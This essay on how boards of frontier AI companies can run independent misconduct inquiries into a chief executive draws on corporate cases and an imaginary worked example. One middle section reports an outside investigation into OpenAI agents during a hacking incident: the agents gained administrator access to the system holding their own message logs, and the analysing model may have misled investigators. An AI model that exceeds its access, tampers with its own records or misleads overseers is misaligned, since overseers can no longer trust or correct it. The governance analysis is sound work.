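The full board should then hand the inquiry to a special committee with its own budget and the power to hire whomever it likes. This formal step matters in Delaware because a director can normally see the legal advice the company receives. An accused chief executive who sits on the board could ask to read the lawyers' advice about him, but the board can usually refuse if it has openly formed a committee with separate lawyers.

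### Who is independent enough

When shareholders sue directors on a company's behalf, the board can set up a committee to decide whether the lawsuit should continue. Delaware's courts apply their strictest test of whether directors can fairly judge their colleagues to these committees. Under *Zapata v. Maldonado* (1981), the committee must prove that it was independent, acted in good faith and investigated reasonably, and even then the judge can overrule it. An ordinary internal inquiry doesn't have to pass this test, but a committee that would fail it will struggle to convince staff or investors.

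In 2003 a judge ruled that two Stanford professors on Oracle's board had not proved they were independent enough to investigate fellow directors accused of insider trading. Their 1,110-page report had recommended that the case end. One of the accused was also a Stanford professor and had taught one of the investigators, and others had given Stanford large sums or were considering it. The judge did not accuse the professors of dishonesty, but said that friendship and gratitude influence people as well as money. The lawsuit continued until late 2004, when the court threw out the claims for lack of evidence, so Oracle's choice of investigators made the accused directors wait well over a year longer to clear their names.

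The courts tolerate ordinary friendship. In *Beam v. Stewart* (2004), the Delaware Supreme Court refused to assume that directors were biased merely because they moved in the same social circle as Martha Stewart, who controlled the company. But in the Blue Bell ice-cream case, it doubted the independence of a director who owed his career to the chief executive's family. A 2025 Delaware law made it harder to challenge the independence of listed companies' directors in disputes over deals with insiders.

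A frontier AI company should ask each candidate for the investigating committee about shareholdings and any other ties to the company or its chief executive. A director may run a start-up that depends on the company's models, invest alongside the chief executive, or owe her seat to him. She should disclose these ties in writing, and the committee should publish the ones that matter.

Sometimes a board has no director who is both independent of the events and knowledgeable enough to investigate them. Herbert Winokur, the third member of Enron's investigating committee, had chaired the board's finance committee during the events. The report therefore states that the passages judging the board give the views of only Powers and Raymond Troubh, who had both joined the board that autumn. This is a reasonable compromise if the newcomers are in the majority.

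The investigators need the same scrutiny. Holder had written to officials on Uber's behalf in 2016, opposing fingerprint checks for drivers, and two early investors, Mitch and Freada Kapor, complained publicly that Uber had chosen insiders to investigate itself. A firm that hopes for more work from the company also has a reason to go easy on it. To address this, the committee can bar the firm from other work for the company for two or three years.

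### The questions OpenAI let METR ask

In July and August 2026, OpenAI let two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations, examine how its agents had behaved during the Hugging Face hack. OpenAI said it had also brought in advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, to validate its own findings. METR's inquiry is the best recent example of a frontier AI company letting outsiders investigate something embarrassing, although it examined the conduct of AI models rather than that of a chief executive.

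METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) sets out the terms of the investigation. The researchers worked at OpenAI's premises for six days and took no payment, though they used about $400,000 of free computing credits. Their seven questions included which models took part, what instructions those models had, and whether they tried to hide their actions. OpenAI limited the period to June 26 to July 13. The scope excluded how training had produced the behaviour, whether the company's safeguards worked, and whether its own investigation and planned repairs were any good.

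Casar (2026), a member of Congress, complained to Altman that "hand-picked investigators" could not look at the agents' earlier activity in May or at the reported compromise of OpenAI's own systems after July 13. He also wrote that OpenAI's security systems had flagged suspicious activity on June 27 and July 5, and that the company had let evaluations continue each time. METR recorded that OpenAI did pause some evaluations after the second warning, then approved a restart on July 7. Nobody asked METR to find out who approved the restart or what they knew, though that was probably the most important question for anyone trying to hold OpenAI's leaders to account.

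The terms of reference should begin with the decisions in dispute, name the people who made them, and let investigators follow the evidence beyond the period first set for the investigation. The accused should have no say in choosing the questions. The committee should put the scope in writing before work begins and name someone neutral to settle disagreements about it.

OpenAI's next use of outsiders suggests why the terms of an outside review should be precise. In November 2026 it signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research and two other organisations to carry out assessments inside the company. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of partners but judged that the access fell short of Altman's promise in September to match employee-level access. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit*, reported that by early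 December Apollo's head of research was complaining that OpenAI had interpreted the whole assessment as "one part of one model's training". OpenAI called this a mischaracterisation. Both sides may sincerely believe their own reading of a vague agreement.

### Records and access

Investigators should secure the records before the accused learns of the inquiry. Arthur Andersen, Enron's auditor, destroyed large quantities of Enron documents in October and November 2001, while the authorities were beginning to ask questions. To secure a chief executive's records, investigators should copy the executive's email, work phone, chat messages and calendar, and have automatic deletion switched off across the company. An outside firm should do the copying, because the company's IT staff answer to the chief executive.

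METR had similar trouble. OpenAI collected the main record of the agents' messages on July 20, but by July 19 some agents had obtained administrator access to the system that stored it. METR thought it unlikely that they had altered the record but could not rule it out. OpenAI had also deactivated and encrypted the main model, which kept it safe but prevented METR from testing it.

At the end of July, METR had published its view of how incidents should be investigated, which The Decoder summarised in *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. METR's inquiry only partly met that standard.

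| What METR recommends | What it had at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| Freedom to run every model involved | One of the two main models; OpenAI had locked away the other |
| Complete transcripts of the agents' work | About 1,300, covering most of the relevant activity, with small gaps |
| Interviews with staff | Conversations with nine researchers |
| Searches of the training data | None; training was out of scope |
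| A judgement on the planned repairs | None; also out of scope |

OpenAI deserves some credit. It had planned a single two-day visit but invited the researchers back twice when they pointed out gaps in their data. For the last visit, it supplied 1,196 transcripts, compared with the 285 or so they had worked with before.

The researchers could not read that much material, so they used GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, to analyse it. Other copies of the same model had taken part in the hack. METR acknowledged that the model had often been too charitable about the agents' motives, and that it could not rule out that the model had misled the researchers. A committee investigating a chief executive would run a similar risk if it let his staff choose which emails its lawyers read, so it should bring its own people and tools.

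No private inquiry can force outsiders to cooperate. Fastow and two colleagues refused to answer most or all of the Powers committee's questions, and WorldCom's former chief executive refused an interview. A company can require current employees to cooperate and write the same duty into executives' contracts for the years after they leave. The investigation's report should name any important witness who refused to cooperate. Common Dreams quoted two experts who want a federal body with the power to compel documents and testimony after serious AI incidents, since the only people known to have examined the Hugging Face hack did so with OpenAI's consent.

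### Protecting the people who talk

OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, its technical contact for METR, within weeks of METR's report. Whatever the reason for the dismissal, witnesses in the company's next inquiry will remember it.

Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*, propose that an outside party regularly check whether a company is following its own safety framework. These reviews are more routine than an investigation after a crisis, but they also face the problem of frightened or loyal witnesses. Homewood and colleagues expect employees to censor themselves because they fear retaliation or doubt that speaking will change anything. Employees also want to protect their pay, and a whole team may keep quiet if a launch or a higher share price would benefit all of them. Some worry that talking would break a confidentiality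 agreement or expose the company to a lawsuit.

Their remedies are anonymous surveys, private interviews, whistleblower protection, and clear instructions from management about what employees may tell the reviewer. They also suggest bonuses for compliance, but these make less sense in a misconduct inquiry, where the accused could say the company had paid for the testimony against him.

The committee should issue the instructions in writing, and they should release employees from any confidentiality duty that would stop them from talking to the investigators. Nobody should dismiss, demote or discipline a witness during the inquiry, or for a year afterwards, without the committee's approval. The company can still punish a witness for wrongdoing, but independent directors would check the reason first.

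The investigators also have to tell each witness that they can keep the witness's name out of the report and away from management, but cannot promise that a court will never order the company to reveal it.

### The reply and the standard of proof

The accused needs to hear the allegations, see the main documents and answer them before anyone reaches a conclusion. This protects an innocent chief executive and also the board, whose decision will look arbitrary without it. Investigators should interview the accused after everyone else, and allow him to bring a lawyer and suggest further witnesses.

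He should get a second chance to respond once a draft exists. British public inquiries send people the passages that criticise them and invite a response. This is called Maxwellisation, after the publisher Robert Maxwell, who challenged a government investigation of him around 1970. It catches mistakes but can be slow. The Chilcot inquiry into the Iraq War took seven years, partly because of these exchanges. For a report on a few conversations, a deadline of ten days is enough.

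The terms should also state how sure the investigators must be. The usual standard in civil cases, that a claim is more likely true than not, suits this purpose because the worst outcome for a chief executive is losing a job. Requiring proof beyond reasonable doubt could keep a chief executive who had probably lied in charge, while a lower standard, such as reasonable suspicion, could let rivals use gossip to remove one.

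For each allegation, the investigators should conclude that it is established, that it is disproved, or that the evidence does not settle it. If two executives remember a conversation differently and no message records it, the investigators should report the matter as unsettled. The directors, not the investigators, should decide on the consequences, including whether the chief executive must go, and give their own reasons. WilmerHale made that judgment itself when it found that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal".

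### The report and what follows it

The investigators should write a full report, because if lawyers only brief a committee aloud, a later board or a court has no record to check. The report should set out each allegation, the evidence on both sides, the accused person's response and the conclusion. The committee should promise to publish the report before it knows the findings. If it waits and then decides not to publish, people will reasonably suspect that it would have published different findings.

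METR's report came out on August 26, the same day as OpenAI's own. OpenAI had the right to remove any non-public information, and it allowed only thirty direct quotations from the models' reasoning, compared with more than a hundred in METR's private version. In return, METR could state at the top of the report whether OpenAI had removed anything important to METR's conclusions. METR wrote that OpenAI had not, except where noted in the text. Other inquiries should include a statement like this.

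METR refused payment, but it still had a conflict of interest because it depends on good relations with AI companies. It acknowledged that it had worried about discouraging them from inviting outsiders in future. These considerations "impacted judgment calls" in drafting, editing and redaction, though METR stood by its conclusions. In the online discussion *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior, reasoning*, one reader blamed OpenAI for the restrictive terms and called for the access and editorial independence that the US government's plane-crash investigators have.

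Senator Josh Hawley gave OpenAI until October 1 to answer 16 questions, according to *A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident* (Stanciuc, 2026). *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) reported that he then invited Altman to a hearing on September 30, and that Altman declined. METR's president testified there.

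After an inquiry, someone also needs to check that the company carries out the recommendations. At WorldCom, a federal court had appointed Richard Breeden, a former head of the SEC, as monitor. He made 78 recommendations for governing the company, which it agreed to adopt. Uber's board unanimously adopted the 47 recommendations from its inquiry, but no court monitored whether the company followed them.

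Regular compliance reviews could do part of this work at an AI company. Homewood and colleagues describe three levels of ambition.

| | Minimalist | More ambitious | Comprehensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who reviews | A large accounting firm | An accounting firm and a model evaluator such as METR | An accounting firm and subject experts |
| Evidence | Published policies and organisation charts | Also internal reports and staff interviews | Also technical systems and how staff apply the rules in practice |
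| What the public learns | That a review took place | The overall result | A summary report |
| Effect on development and releases | None | Some wait until the company complies in a few key areas | Some wait until the company complies in key areas |
| Timing | When the company chooses | Every year | Every year |

The minimalist compliance review would be nearly useless after a governance crisis, because outsiders would learn only that a review had taken place. Even the comprehensive review checks only whether a company follows its framework, and a weak framework is easy to follow. But a yearly compliance review might have caught a chief executive who falsely reported that a safety review was complete.

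Homewood and colleagues' comparison of reviewers is also useful for choosing investigators. They rate law firms as skilled at interviews but poor at understanding frontier AI, and evaluation firms the other way round. A committee investigating a disputed safety review probably needs one of each, with one clearly in charge.

### Objections to a public report

Lawyers will usually advise a board against publishing an investigation's findings, mainly because the company can lose legal privilege by doing so. In 2017 a federal judge in Texas ruled that Baylor University had given up attorney-client privilege over a law firm's investigation of sexual assault by releasing the findings and recommendations. Some of the lawyers' working papers were still protected under a separate rule.

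The best remedy is to produce two documents from the start. One is a factual report written for publication. The other is advice about lawsuits and liability, which a different law firm writes for the committee alone. Publishing the factual report gives away less because it was never meant to be secret. This arrangement costs more, and a court may still order the company to produce interview notes. But secrecy protects less than boards tend to think, as the testimony in *Musk v. Altman* showed.

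The chief executive might sue for defamation over the report. In the United States, a public figure has to show that the publisher knew a statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was true, and the head of a frontier AI company is almost certainly a public figure. Such a claim would be hard to win against a report that quotes documents and includes the executive's response. Junior employees have more legal protection and less responsibility for what happened, so the report can usually describe them by role.

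Trade secrets are a more serious concern at an AI company than at Uber, but a dispute about what a chief executive told his directors seldom depends on how a model works. Investigators can read technical files in a supervised room, with a log of everything they open, as Homewood and colleagues suggest for compliance reviews. The committee should hear from the company but make the final decision on redactions itself, and it should put technical detail in a confidential annex.

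The worry that witnesses will say less if they expect publication is harder to answer. Some surely will, but others may say more, because they have seen private inquiries come to nothing and don't want to risk their careers for another. I know of no good measurement of which effect is larger, and it probably varies by company.

Delay also does harm, since a company with an absent or weakened leader may lose staff and customers. The Powers committee took about three months to examine very complicated corporate accounts, and a dispute over a few conversations should take less time. METR suggests publishing a quick, narrow report first and a full one later, so that people have the basic facts while the work continues.

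### An illustration: allegations against a chief executive

The following company, people and dates are imaginary. The company has seven directors, including the chief executive and the president. On Monday, March 1, 2027, two executives give the audit committee chair a memo with copies of messages. They allege that in January the chief executive told the board that outside experts had finished reviewing whether a new model could help make biological weapons, when no such review had taken place.

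All five outside directors heard what he said in January, so they are all witnesses. The board therefore appoints two new directors, from a list it vetted in advance, to form a majority of the three-person special committee. The third member takes no part in findings about the January meeting.

The committee adopts these terms of reference:

1. The committee alone directs the inquiry. It may extend the questions, and it will publish any change to these terms.
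2. The investigators will establish what the chief executive told the board about the review, whether it was true, what he knew at the time, and whether he misled the board about safety on other occasions since January 2025.
3. They will also establish whether anyone punished or threatened people who objected.
4. They may see any company record and question any employee. The company releases employees from confidentiality duties towards them.
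5. For twelve months after the report, nobody may dismiss or discipline a witness without the approval of the committee or, once it has dissolved, of the audit committee.
6. The chief executive will see the main documents before his interview, and anyone whom the draft criticises will have ten days to respond.
7. The investigators will decide each allegation on whether it is more likely true than not, and will say so where the evidence does not settle it.
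8. They will write a factual report for publication. A separate law firm will advise the committee on legal risk.
9. The committee will decide on redactions, and the investigators will state whether any of them affects the conclusions.

| Date in 2027 | Inside the inquiry | What staff and investors hear |
|---|---|---|
| March 1–3 | The audit committee uses a standing power to hire an outside lawyer and copy the records; it pauses any sale of the company's shares | Nothing |
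| March 4 | The board meets, hears the allegations with the chief executive present, appoints the committee and puts him on paid leave | The same written statement, within the hour |
| March 5–April 2 | Investigators read records and interview witnesses, beginning with the two accusers | A progress note on March 24, without findings |
| April 5–6 | The chief executive answers questions, having received the documents on March 30 | Nothing new |
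| April 16–26 | People whom the draft criticises respond | Confirmation of the publication date |
| May 7 | The investigators deliver the final report | Nothing new |
| May 12 | The outside directors and the new members hear the chief executive and vote | Nothing until the report is ready |
| May 14 | The committee publishes the report, and the board its decision and reasons | A staff meeting and a call with investors, as the report appears |
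| November 12 | An outside reviewer reports on the promised changes and on any retaliation | The reviewer's summary |

The finance chief runs the company in the meantime. She is neither an accuser nor a witness, and she has agreed not to take the job permanently, so she gains nothing from a finding against her boss. The board's safety committee must approve every model release, and the disputed model stays on hold until outside experts have reviewed it.

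Paid leave is a harsh step against someone who may be innocent. It is justified here because the allegation concerns safety and comes with documents, and because he could otherwise pressure witnesses every day. If the memo had contained only one person's recollection, the board might have left him in place, taken safety decisions away from him and forbidden him to discuss the matter with staff.

The March 4 statement says the board has received allegations about the accuracy of what the chief executive told it about a safety review. It adds that the board has made no finding and that he denies the allegations. It also says who is in charge and when the report will appear. This is far more than OpenAI's staff learned in November 2023, and it gives staff a reason to wait before signing anything.

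The company should give investors the same statement it gives staff. Just before the statement goes out, the chair should call the largest partner and ask it to support the inquiry publicly, whatever it thinks of the chief executive. Once buyers know about the inquiry, the company should try to let any planned share sale go ahead, so that employees' money does not depend on the chief executive's return. The buyers may refuse, so the board should not promise that the sale will happen.

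If the investigators find that the experts did carry out the review and the accusers misread the messages, he returns to work on May 14 with a published record that clears him. If they find that he lied, the directors can dismiss him and point staff to the evidence the same morning.
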